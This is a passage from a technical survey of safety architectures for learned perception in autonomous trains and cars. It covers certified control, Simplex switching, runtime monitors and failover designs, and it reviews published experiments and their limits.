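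Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code matches its specification. They also used an automated theorem prover to check the central geometric step, for rows of up to about 100 points. The specification seems to contain a small error. It allows each point to lie slightly above or below its row and adds this deviation once to the permitted gap between rows, but it should add it twice because points in neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions. With rows 20 cm apart and a deviation of 2 cm, an obstacle 23 cm tall could fit between them, although the stated limit is 22 cm. The error is easy to correct, but the theorem prover could not have found it because it checked only points along a single line.

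The checker has 32 lines of code and the doer 2,162, almost 70 times as many. However, all but 98 of the doer's lines belong to general-purpose libraries, so the ratio depends mostly on how one counts libraries. Adding a neural network would make the doer much larger without changing the checker.

The team tried the system on a model car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates when there was confetti but the way was clear. When the team altered the doer to discard the points on the cables, the checker rejected the certificate. The team gives no error rates, so the tests show only that the idea can work.

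The lidar version also lacked digital signatures on the sensor readings. Without them, a faulty doer could invent points, so the design would fail the malicious-doer test. Timing tests suggest that signatures are practical, since the fastest method signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

The certificate has other limits. A paper bag can leave the same hole as a rock, and a tall but very thin object can stand between the points. Distance is a bigger problem for trains. Ruling out an obstacle 30 cm high, about the height of a person lying on the track, requires rows no more than 0.19 degrees apart at 91 m, the stopping distance from 40 km/h. At 684 m, the stopping distance from 120 km/h, the rows must be no more than 0.025 degrees apart.

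Cameras can see further than lidar, but a pixel does not prove that the space in front of it is empty. For road lanes, Jackson and colleagues designed a certificate containing the camera image and the positions of the lane lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to test whether they match markings in the image. It caught several errors in recordings from a real driver-assistance system, but also rejected a correct result where the paint had faded. Jackson and colleagues consider this certificate less trustworthy than the lidar one.

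### The KI-LOK experiment

The German project KI-LOK applied certified control to railway signals. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train moving through a small shunting yard, where signals show either stop or proceed. They described the yard and the train's controller in B, a mathematical language that railway engineers have long used to prove properties of software. The controller was safe if perception was perfect. The experiment replaced perfect perception with the output of a real neural network, a version of the YOLOv8 image detector trained on the yard's signals.

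At each step, the simulation picked a random video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and passed it to the network. It then either moved the train (75% probability) or changed something in the yard, such as a signal (25%). A run ended when the train could go no further or a safety-critical situation arose.

Gruteser and colleagues tested two protections. The certificate checker cut the supposed signal out of the image and looked for expected features, such as its outline, with conventional image processing. If it did not find them, it rejected the detection. The other protection, a safety shield in the B model, used a map of the signals. It ignored detections where the map showed no signal, and stopped the train if the network found nothing where there should have been one. The team ran each combination 500 times:

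| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a safety-critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 6.4 | 100% |
| Off | On, except for stop signals | 6.1 | 100% |
| Off | On | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| On | Off | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| On | On, except for stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| On | On | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The two perfect scores are misleading because in those runs the network soon reported a nonexistent stop signal, and the train stopped before it reached a real one. Either protection solved this problem. The certificate checker rejected every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, including detections of real stop signals.

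Those rejections explain why adding the full checker to the shield made the train less safe. When a lidar certificate fails, the train stops, but when the checker in KI-LOK rejected a stop signal, the controller received no stop signal and the train could run past it. Exempting stop signals from the check raised the share of safe runs from 63.0% to 80.4%. This is no better than the 82.8% with the shield alone, though the difference between those two figures is small enough to be chance. A checker of this kind should therefore require evidence only for signals that permit the train to proceed.

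Even the best combination ended in a safety-critical situation in 86 of 500 runs. The certificate checker checks only the network's output, so it cannot find a signal that the network has missed. The shield can, but it no longer applies if the network correctly reads a signal as permitting movement and the signal then changes to stop. If the network misses that change, the train passes a stop signal.

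These percentages are weak evidence of how often a real train would fail, because the network was imperfect and the simulation placed every detection at the same distance. The simulation also drew a new random image at each step, whereas a camera on a moving train captures the same signal in the same light many times in succession. A miss in one image therefore makes a miss in the next more likely.

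The shield works as well as it does because signals stay where the map shows them. Obstacles such as fallen trees can't be mapped in advance, so to protect against them in the same way, a checker would have to treat the track as blocked until it had evidence that the track was clear. The lidar certificate provides such evidence, but only as far ahead as the lidar points are dense enough.

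## The Simplex design

When a checker blocks a command, something else has to control the system. A Simplex design therefore adds a second, simpler controller that engineers have verified, and switches to it while it can still keep the system safe.

### Sha's idea

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues proposed the Simplex design in 1994 as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026). Sha set out the principle more generally in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

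The design has three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It may be a learned component, and nobody has to verify it.
- The safety controller is less capable but simple enough to verify.
- The switching logic monitors the system and decides which controller's commands take effect. Engineers must verify it too.

Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct regardless of errors in the fast program.

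If the switching logic on a moving train waits until a bad command has caused visible harm, the safety controller may be unable to undo the harm. The logic therefore needs a predefined test for which situations the safety controller can still handle.

### The recoverable region

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) gives the theory behind the Simplex design. Run-time assurance is the general name for designs that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or change the unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed from states that are safe. If a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, its state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but unsafe because no controller can prevent the crash.

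The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the system within the allowed states from then on. It depends on the safety controller and the surroundings, so a train with better brakes has a larger recoverable region.

At each decision, the switching logic applies the following rule:

1. Predict the state that the high-performance controller's command would produce by the next decision.
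2. If that state is inside the recoverable region, let the command through.
3. Otherwise, hand control to the safety controller now.

A system that starts inside the region can then never leave it, because every command that the logic lets through leads to another state inside the region, and the safety controller keeps the system inside by definition. The proof holds for any high-performance controller, so developers can retrain a neural network without repeating it. But it holds only if the logic has the correct current state and predicts the next one correctly. Engineers usually add a buffer because no model is exact.

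A checker that only vetoes commands offers less protection. If it blocked a command for more power, a train travelling at 100 km/h would keep rolling and could still pass the end of its movement authority. ATP avoids this because it applies the brakes itself, which makes its braking curve a switching boundary in the Simplex sense. The difference between Simplex and an ordinary Doer-Checker design is clearer when stopping is dangerous. If a tunnel is on fire, for example, a safety controller could drive the train slowly to the exit.

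The safety controller can also hand control back. If it did so as soon as the train was back inside the boundary, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. Designers therefore often require the train to return well inside the boundary first, or to behave safely for a set time.

### Computing the boundary

Engineers can calculate the recoverable region before the system enters service and store it as a formula or table, so the switching logic has very little to compute. But Hobbs and colleagues explain that the calculation can become intractable for systems with many variables, and that the available methods often find only part of the true region. The safety controller then takes over earlier than it needs to.

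The alternative is to simulate the safety controller's recovery manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. This adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but it needs more onboard computing power, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, uses this design. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn and whose aircraft had then dropped more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds.

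Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach, given stated limits on the errors in the model. A single simulated path does not allow for those errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested reachability analysis on a one-tenth-scale racing car and in simulation. The software had 25 milliseconds to calculate where the current command could take the car over the next second. If any of those positions overlapped with an obstacle, a wall or another car's predicted path, the safety controller took over.

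They ran three controllers in simulation, with and without Simplex. They reported how often collisions occurred for each combination of speed, traffic and obstacles. Added together, their percentages give these totals:

| High-performance controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Following a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
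| Steering towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex helped the neural network a great deal but did not make it safe. The gap-following controller had more collisions with Simplex than without it, although Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell. All ten of its collisions with Simplex occurred at the lowest speed, in settings where it had none without Simplex.

The experiment did not meet the theory's conditions, so these results do not contradict it. Musau and colleagues had not verified the safety controller, and looking one second ahead cannot rule out a collision that becomes unavoidable later. In additional tests, they eliminated all collisions by looking further ahead, but the safety controller then drove much more of the time.

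Uncertainty also reduced the share of time that the neural network drove the car. The network drove 80% of the time when the software had exact values for the car's position and its model's parameters, 37% when the parameters could be wrong by up to 40%, and 18% when the software also had to estimate the car's position.

Switching can also be abrupt, especially if the safety controller always brakes hard. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative called active set invariance filtering, which calculates the safe command closest to the one proposed. As a train approached its boundary, such a filter could first reduce power and then brake lightly. The filter needs more calculation than a switch, so there is more to verify.

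### The boundary for a train

A train's boundary is much easier to calculate than a racing car's because the train moves along a fixed path and its safety controller can simply brake. Engineers can derive the formula for the boundary offline, so only its inputs, such as speed, gradient and the length of track known to be clear, need updating during the journey.

With a deceleration of 0.9 m/s² and a reaction time of 2 seconds, the stopping-distance formula puts a train inside the recoverable region if

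2v + v²/1.8 ≤ s

where v is its speed in metres per second and s is the distance confirmed clear. For 300 m, the highest permitted speed is 21.5 m/s, or about 77 km/h. The train covers 43 m before the brakes take hold and 257 m while braking. If rails were slippery enough to halve the deceleration, 300 m would permit only 56 km/h.

The switching logic must also allow for the time until its next decision. Suppose it decides every half second and the train is accelerating at 0.5 m/s² from 20 m/s (72 km/h). The train could stop within 262 m if it braked now. Half a second later, it would be 10 m further on and moving slightly faster, so it would need 268 m to stop. The logic must therefore switch once less than 278 m is confirmed clear, which is 16 m more than the current stopping distance.

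The far end of the confirmed track acts like the end of a movement authority. As the train advances, its sensors normally confirm more track and move this point forward. If fog prevents this, the point stays where it is, and the train brakes to a stop before reaching it. The train can therefore stop safely after a sudden loss of sight, provided nothing enters the track after the sensors have confirmed it.

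### Neural networks under a hypervisor

The switching logic offers no protection if a fault in the neural network's software can disable it. In a 2025 preprint, Nesti and colleagues separated the switching logic from that software on a single computer chip. They used a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides processors, memory and devices between operating systems.

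One domain runs the neural network under Linux, and the design treats everything in it as untrustworthy. The other contains the safety controller and switching logic, and it handles the motors and the sensors that the safety functions need. The network receives measurements from the safety domain and returns a proposed command, but it cannot operate the motors itself.

#### The pendulum

Nesti and colleagues ran their first test on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven horizontal arm with a free-swinging pole at its end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. They trained a small neural network in simulation to do this and used a conventional linear controller as the safety controller.

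The recoverable region was calculated offline. The state x consists of the two angles and their rates of change. A matrix P describes an ellipsoid inside the true recoverable region. The logic calculates the instability index xᵀPx, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. It switches to the safety controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1.

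In the reported test, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The logic switched to the safety controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. The logic also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time. In 10,000 measurements, the longest delay from measurement to command was 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

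The switching rule requires the logic to predict the next state, but Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save time and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region. They report that the omission never caused a problem, but it weakens the guarantee, since one bad command could in principle move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state.

#### The rover

The second test is closer to a train. A four-wheeled rover drove along a corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide, with two bends and a few obstacles. A neural network steered it and set its speed using lidar distances. The safety domain, which had no learned component, used the same lidar to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a human operator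 allowed it to continue.

Nesti and colleagues tried four situations:

- With the speed command fixed near the rover's maximum of about 3 m/s, the rover approached a wall, and the zones stopped it before it hit.
- In a normal run, the network reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.
- When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the logic triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.
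- In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more and entered the zones several times. The logic limited its speed, and it reached the end without a stop or a collision.

The hypervisor added very little delay. More than 99% of round trips between the domains took 10 microseconds or less.

The protection was weaker at the sides than in front. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. They justified this partly by noting that the network cannot normally command more than 1 m/s, so the safety case relied on a property of the component that the design treats as untrustworthy. The rover survived a simulated attack that broke this assumption, but this does not prove that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

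These experiments show that the switching works and is fast enough, but they give no failure rate that a railway could use. A railway would also need stronger separation, because both domains share one chip and the rover's safety domain ran on a reduced version of Linux. Nesti and colleagues chose a single chip because many autonomous machines have little spare room or power. A train has more of both and could carry separate computers. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company that develops the hypervisor.

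### Obstacles that nobody has detected

The Simplex guarantee covers only hazards that appear in the state available to the switching logic. The F-16 system has a map of the ground, and Musau and colleagues assumed that their car had data on the position and speed of every other car. The rover measured distances to nearby walls and boxes directly. A train has no map of fallen trees and would have to detect them from hundreds of metres away.

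Suppose a learned detector reports 300 m of clear track but has missed a person lying 200 m ahead. The logic calculates that the train, travelling at 77 km/h, is inside the recoverable region, so it does not switch, but the train can no longer stop before reaching the person. If the detector misses 1% of obstacles, perfectly verified switching and braking do not reduce that figure.

One reply is to limit the train's speed so that it can always stop within the track its sensors have confirmed clear, and to treat all other track as blocked. The train then slows when a camera fails or fog blocks its view. This improves safety because many sensor failures only cause delays. It does not help when the system wrongly confirms that the track is clear, so the confirmation needs strong evidence. A lidar certificate could provide that evidence within the range where the lidar's points are dense enough.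 Checks for unfamiliar inputs could catch only some wrong confirmations.

People can also walk onto track that was clear a moment ago. A train takes about 26 seconds to stop from 77 km/h, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 m/s to cover 39 m. To guarantee that nobody could walk into its path, the train would have to confirm that a strip up to 39 m wide on each side of the track was empty. That is impossible at a station, where passengers stand next to the rails. Like drivers today, any practical safety case has to assume that most people will stay where they are.

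Limiting speed also makes journeys longer. The following times are for 60 km without stops on a line with a limit of 120 km/h, using the same braking values:

| Track confirmed clear | Highest speed | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 42 km/h | 85 min |
| 200 m | 62 km/h | 58 min |
| 300 m | 77 km/h | 46 min |
| 500 m | 102 km/h | 35 min |
| 684 m | 120 km/h | 30 min |

A sight distance of 300 m along the whole route would thus increase the journey time by more than 50%. The delay is smaller if only some sections restrict the view, but braking and accelerating for each one also take time. With a service deceleration of 0.6 m/s² and an acceleration of 0.3 m/s², ten separate one-kilometre sections at 77 km/h would add about four and a half minutes. On a branch line with a limit of 80 km/h, 300 m of confirmed track along all 60 km would add only a minute and a half.

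## Runtime monitoring of the learned component

A switching rule cannot react to an obstacle that the detector has missed. A runtime monitor usually cannot independently determine whether somebody is on the track, so it looks for indirect signs of such an error while the train is running. It can check whether the image is unusually dark, whether the network's output is unstable, or whether an object has vanished between two images. A miss is more likely in each of these cases.

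*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) described a basic runtime monitor for cars, called a supervisor. It compares each input with the training data and, if the two differ too much, hands control to software that doesn't use machine learning. Monitors can also examine the neural network's internal activity, outputs and operating conditions.

### Unfamiliar inputs

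Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple out-of-distribution monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It works as follows:

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
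2. Fit a statistical distribution to each of these four properties.
3. Mark the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%, as too rare in training to be trusted.
4. In service, calculate the same properties for each new image and reject the image if any of them is extreme.

This method can detect fog, glare or a noisy sensor before the network processes the image. It is much less likely to detect a strange object in good light. For example, a person in a kangaroo costume on a sunny day would hardly change any of the four properties. Recognising unfamiliar content requires a monitor that can interpret the scene, which usually means another learned component that is just as hard to verify.

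### Uncertainty inside the network

Most detectors give each result a confidence score, and the simplest monitor rejects results with a low score. But neural networks often give high scores to wrong results, and when the network misses a person, there may be no result to score.

Monte Carlo dropout measures uncertainty by running the network on the same image perhaps 20 times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. If 19 runs detect a person in the same place, the result is stable, but if only nine runs detect a person, the monitor rejects the result. This can expose a miss, because some runs may detect a person whom the full network missed. However, if all 20 runs miss the person, the monitor reports low uncertainty. The method needs a fast computer, because at ten images a second each run can take only 5 milliseconds.

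A monitor can also compare the network's internal activity with its activity during training. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores a record of which neurons were on or off for the training images. In service, it flags a result as less reliable if the pattern is not in the record. Requiring an exact match would reject too many good results, so the developers increase the tolerance for small differences in steps until the patterns still rejected tend to come with wrong results.

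Dario and colleagues used a related method on the runway network. They recorded the range of values in its last layer for correct detections, so that the monitor could reject later detections with values outside that range. But the monitor has nothing to check if the network detects nothing on the track.

### Plausibility of the output

A monitor can also compare the network's output with earlier images, a map or the known geometry of the track. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers et al., 2026) describes a Dutch trial that used earlier images and a map. Between June and September 2025, a train without passengers made 49 GoA 4 runs on and around the line from Hengelo to Enschede, with a safety driver on board.

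The perception system processed ten images a second and passed the detections to a tracker, which predicted where each known object should appear next, matched new detections to these predictions and corrected its estimates. For example, if a train travelling at 10 m/s detects a stationary person 70 m ahead, the person should be 69 m ahead in the next image. If the network misses the person in one image, the tracker can still estimate their position from its prediction. The control system also kept obstacles in memory for some time after they disappeared, so that the train would not start too early. Neither measure helps if the network never detects the person.

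The control system could also compare detected buffer stops with a digital map, and a railway could use mapped objects to test the detector continuously. If the detector does not report a buffer stop that should be 60 m ahead in clear weather, there is probably a fault in the camera, the neural network or the train's position estimate. Passing this test would be only weak evidence that the detector can find people, because they look very different from buffer stops.

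*How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes geometric checks that the engineering company CLEARSY studied for the International Union of Railways. A network identifies the track, and a conventional checker tests properties such as gauge, parallelism and curvature. CLEARSY argues that safety then depends only on the checker. This claim seems too strong for obstacle detection, because the neighbouring track also has the right gauge, and a person could be lying between rails whose geometry is correct.

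### Leaving the operational design domain

A monitor can often check the operational design domain with plain rules, such as "this line, in daylight, below 40 km/h". Engineers can verify such rules conventionally if the train can measure the conditions. Dario and colleagues checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range for a normal landing, but they could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it. Similarly, a train that can measure its exact position but not visibility cannot apply a rule against running in fog.

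The domain must also reflect the detector's range. In stationary tests in good daylight, the Dutch system consistently detected people at about 50 to 70 m. With the braking values assumed earlier, a train can stop within 50 m only from about 28 km/h or less, and within 70 m only from about 34 km/h or less, whereas the line allows 125 km/h. A monitor would therefore have to enforce a low speed limit wherever safety depended on this detector.

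### What the train does after an alarm

In the Dutch trial, the train's reaction depended on the type of fault. If the control system lost its connection to the perception or positioning system, the train applied its emergency brakes. If perception was still connected but reported that it could not work properly, the train applied full service braking and remained stopped until perception recovered. A single 100-millisecond cycle without a new image or result triggered such a report. Braakman and colleagues confirmed in tests that the train reacted correctly to perception faults.

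Alarms about doubtful results are harder to act on because many of them are false. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of images raises 36 false alarms an hour. Designers can make the train wait for several rejections in a row before braking, but at 120 km/h it travels 17 m in half a second.

Under the Simplex rule, the train could instead treat a rejected image like a brief loss of sight, which confirms no new track. At 77 km/h, with a stopping distance of 300 m and 400 m of confirmed track, the train can continue for more than 4 seconds without an accepted image before it has to brake. Brief false alarms would cause no delay, but lasting ones would stop the train. This only works if the images the monitor accepted earlier were correct.

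### How many errors monitors catch

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images and on deliberately degraded copies. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or located it too inaccurately. They reported errors and rejections as shares of all images. The table converts these figures into the share of wrong results that each monitor caught and the share of correct results that it rejected:

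| Images | Wrong results | Input monitor: wrong results caught | Input monitor: correct results rejected | Network monitor: wrong results caught | Network monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

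A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct results. On the unaltered images, the input monitor did barely better than that. In heavy fog, it caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image, so it was detecting the fog rather than the misses. That is still useful if the train is not supposed to run in heavy fog.

The network monitor did better than chance on the unaltered images and much worse than chance on images with heavy noise. One likely reason is that the noise often kept the network from detecting anything, so the monitor had nothing to examine.

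The monitors and the check on operating conditions together caught 48% of the wrong results on the unaltered images but also rejected 39% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Their monitors were simple and assessed each image separately, so a railway system that tracks objects through a video might do better.

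### Calculating the remaining misses

With a monitor, a dangerous miss remains only if the network overlooks the obstacle and the monitor raises no alarm in time to stop:

remaining misses = miss probability × (1 − share of misses that the monitor catches)

If the network misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, 0.1% of obstacles go undetected. Suppose further training cuts the network's misses to 0.2%. If the monitor still catches 90% of them, only 0.02% of obstacles go undetected. But if it now catches only half, the figure is still 0.1%, and the training has not made the train safer. If it catches 40%, the figure rises to 0.12%, and the train is less safe than before.

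The share of the network's misses that the monitor catches can fall even if the monitor doesn't change. For example, a network might miss the obstacle in 1,000 of 100,000 encounters. If 900 of these misses happen in fog, where the monitor raises an alarm, and 100 in ordinary images, where it does not, the monitor catches 90% of them. If the developers then add foggy images to the training data and the misses in fog fall to 100, the monitor catches only 50% of the misses, although the number it fails to catch is still 100.

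Measuring what share of the network's misses the monitor catches also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, testers need 29 independent misses, and the monitor must raise an alarm for every one. If the network misses 1% of obstacles, collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 encounters, nearly as many as the 3,000 needed to show directly that the whole system misses at most 0.1%. If the network misses 0.2%, it takes about 14,500.

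Testers could cause misses by adding artificial fog or blur, but the runway results suggest that the share of misses the monitor catches would then depend heavily on which disturbance they chose.

### When training makes a monitor less effective

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this loss of effectiveness occurs in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. A neural network, saved at five stages of training, drove the car directly from sensor data. A separate safety monitor without machine learning used lidar to track objects and trigger emergency braking.

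Each of the five versions drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The team first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. To measure directly what share of the crashes the monitor prevented, they then replayed the recorded drive and let the monitor brake only in the last 2 seconds before the crash.

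The fifth version was the safest without the monitor, and the second was the next safest. With the monitor, the order was reversed:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Share of crashes prevented, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
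| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when each ran without the monitor, but the complete car crashed 18% more often with the fifth version than with the second. The extra training had mainly taught the network to handle situations that the monitor would have resolved anyway. Anyone who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%.

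The monitor made every version safer, and with the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Without the monitor, their car crashed about once every 1 to 3 km, far more often than any vehicle fit for service. They examined only one course of training, and their set-up did not count crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. The difference in normal traffic is also so small that it could be due to chance.

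*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) seems to suggest the opposite, since its supervisors improved almost in step with the network. But those supervisors calculated their scores from the network's outputs, so better training could improve both. They also had to recognise unfamiliar images, which is a different task from catching the network's remaining errors.

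A train's safety case therefore cannot carry over the monitor's measured share from one version of the network to the next. Terrosi and colleagues call for retesting the network and monitor together after every change. Each update to an obstacle detector would then require thousands more encounters with obstacles.

### The connected dependability cage

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a cage that combines several checks in a self-driving delivery van. The cage uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone based on its braking distance. A lidar detector checks the zone for obstacles, while a camera validator measures the sharpness of each image and rejects blurred ones. If either check fails, a mode controller triggers an emergency stop, which only a human driver can release.

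The team drove the van towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the safe zone and lidar filters until the van always stopped at least 1 m short of the obstacle and could circle the track without unnecessary stops. They tested the camera validator by hanging a cloth in front of the camera. Because they tuned the system during these tests, the results show that it can work but not how reliably.

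An earlier design of the cage also had a monitor for untested driving situations, but the project did not implement it. A sharp image of an unfamiliar obstacle would therefore pass the camera check, and only the lidar could stop the van. A train needs 28 m to stop from 20 km/h but 684 m from 120 km/h, so the lidar part of the cage would suit a depot or shunting yard much better than a main line.

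### Two railway projects

The EU project SAFEXPLAIN studied how to make deep learning acceptable in safety-critical systems. The project's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes its railway case, led by the Spanish research centre Ikerlan. Deep-learning software locates people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors, and safety-related software uses the results to keep the train from hitting or injuring anyone. Methods that explain the network's decisions were meant to provide evidence for certification and help diagnose faults in service.

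By 2025, the SAFEXPLAIN project had a demonstration system with interchangeable blocks for inference (running the network), supervision and diagnostics. According to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), partners adapted the system to trains, cars and spacecraft, and the network influences decisions but does not make them alone. Ikerlan planned to simulate the inputs and outputs of its algorithms instead of buying costly equipment. This simulation can show whether the supervision reacts correctly to a given fault, but not how often a real camera and network would produce that fault.

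The safe.trAIn project also tried to build a complete safety argument for a learned obstacle detector on a regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how the project listed 22 concerns specific to AI, turned them into requirements that assessors could check and looked for evidence on each. Existing methods were adequate for many of them, including overfitting and inaccurate labels. Four remained open:

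- **Corner cases.** The project could not show that the detector was reliable in rare situations. This would require a way to find such situations in advance, and a dependable out-of-distribution monitor for those that the training had not covered.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address this concern, which also calls for a reliable runtime monitor.
- **Data drift.** The data in service can gradually move away from the training data. Methods for detecting this exist, but the project did not apply them to its train.
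- **Synthetic data.** The project could not show that the difference between computer-generated and real images was harmless.

The first three all depend on runtime monitoring, so a project that adds a monitor to close the gaps in its argument for the network must also prove that the monitor works. The problem with synthetic data makes this harder, because real misses are rare and testers would probably need synthetic images to produce enough of them.

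## Failover to a backup channel, a remote driver or a stop

An alarm from a runtime monitor is useful only if the train has a safer action to take. Failover provides one by detecting that the primary system has failed, transferring control to a backup, and then either continuing in a reduced mode or stopping the train. According to *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), people still handle emergencies and degraded operation up to GoA 3.

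The transfer has to be quick. If a backup needed 30 seconds to start, a train at 80 km/h would cover 667 m with nothing in control. Designers therefore usually keep the backup running all the time, so the transfer only requires switching to its commands.

### Silent and erratic failures

A component fails silently when it stops producing output, for example because its computer has lost power. A timer is enough to detect this. If no command arrives within a few tenths of a second, the switch selects the backup.

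A component fails erratically when it keeps producing output but the output is wrong. Suppose a camera's image freezes while the track is empty. The neural network keeps analysing the same picture and outputs "clear track" ten times a second, so the timer never expires and the system doesn't switch to the backup, even if the backup works.

Failover from an erratic failure therefore needs a checker that can recognise a wrong output. A second driving system is not enough by itself. If one system commands braking and the other commands 80 km/h, one of them is probably wrong, but the switch cannot determine which. It could always choose the more cautious command, but then it could not keep the train moving after a failure.

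### Four designs for a self-driving car

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four failover designs for a highway pilot, a system that drives a car on a motorway without human supervision. An industry working group chose the four as representative of fail-operational designs.

The design called Channel-Wise Doer/Checker/Fallback adds a backup to the basic Doer-Checker pair. It works as follows:

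1. The primary system calculates a path and the commands for steering, power and brakes.
2. The fallback system continuously calculates a different set of commands, which would bring the car to a controlled stop.
3. Both systems send their commands to a monitoring system, which checks them against its own model of the surroundings.
4. Both also send their commands to two simple, identical decision units. These return a copy of what they received to the monitoring system, which can then detect a faulty component that sends different values to different receivers.
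5. The decision units pass on the primary system's commands as long as the monitoring system accepts them. Otherwise they switch to the fallback system.

Any single failure of the three complex systems is meant to end the journey. If the primary system fails, the fallback system stops the car. If the fallback system fails, the primary system stops the car because it no longer has a backup. If the monitoring system stops sending output, commands can no longer be checked for safety, so the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance. It does the same if both driving systems or both decision units are unusable. The most dangerous case is an unsafe command that the monitoring system accepts.

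The other three designs differ mainly in what they do after the first failure:

- **Triple redundancy with voting** uses three complete driving channels with different software. Two simple voters pass on a result on which at least two channels roughly agree. If only one channel still produces output, the voters pass that on unchecked.
- **Doer/Checker/Fallback by layer** gives the primary and fallback systems a checker each. If the fallback layer fails, the primary layer continues to drive normally.
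- **AD-EYE** has a main driving channel, a monitor that sets limits for it using simplified perception, and a fallback that follows paths validated beforehand. Nothing checks the commands of the fallback.

### What the model assumes

Drago and colleagues described each design as a network of components that fail at random. At any time the car is working, has stopped safely or is in an unsafe state. It enters the unsafe state when it follows a dangerous command or the stored stopping manoeuvre goes wrong.

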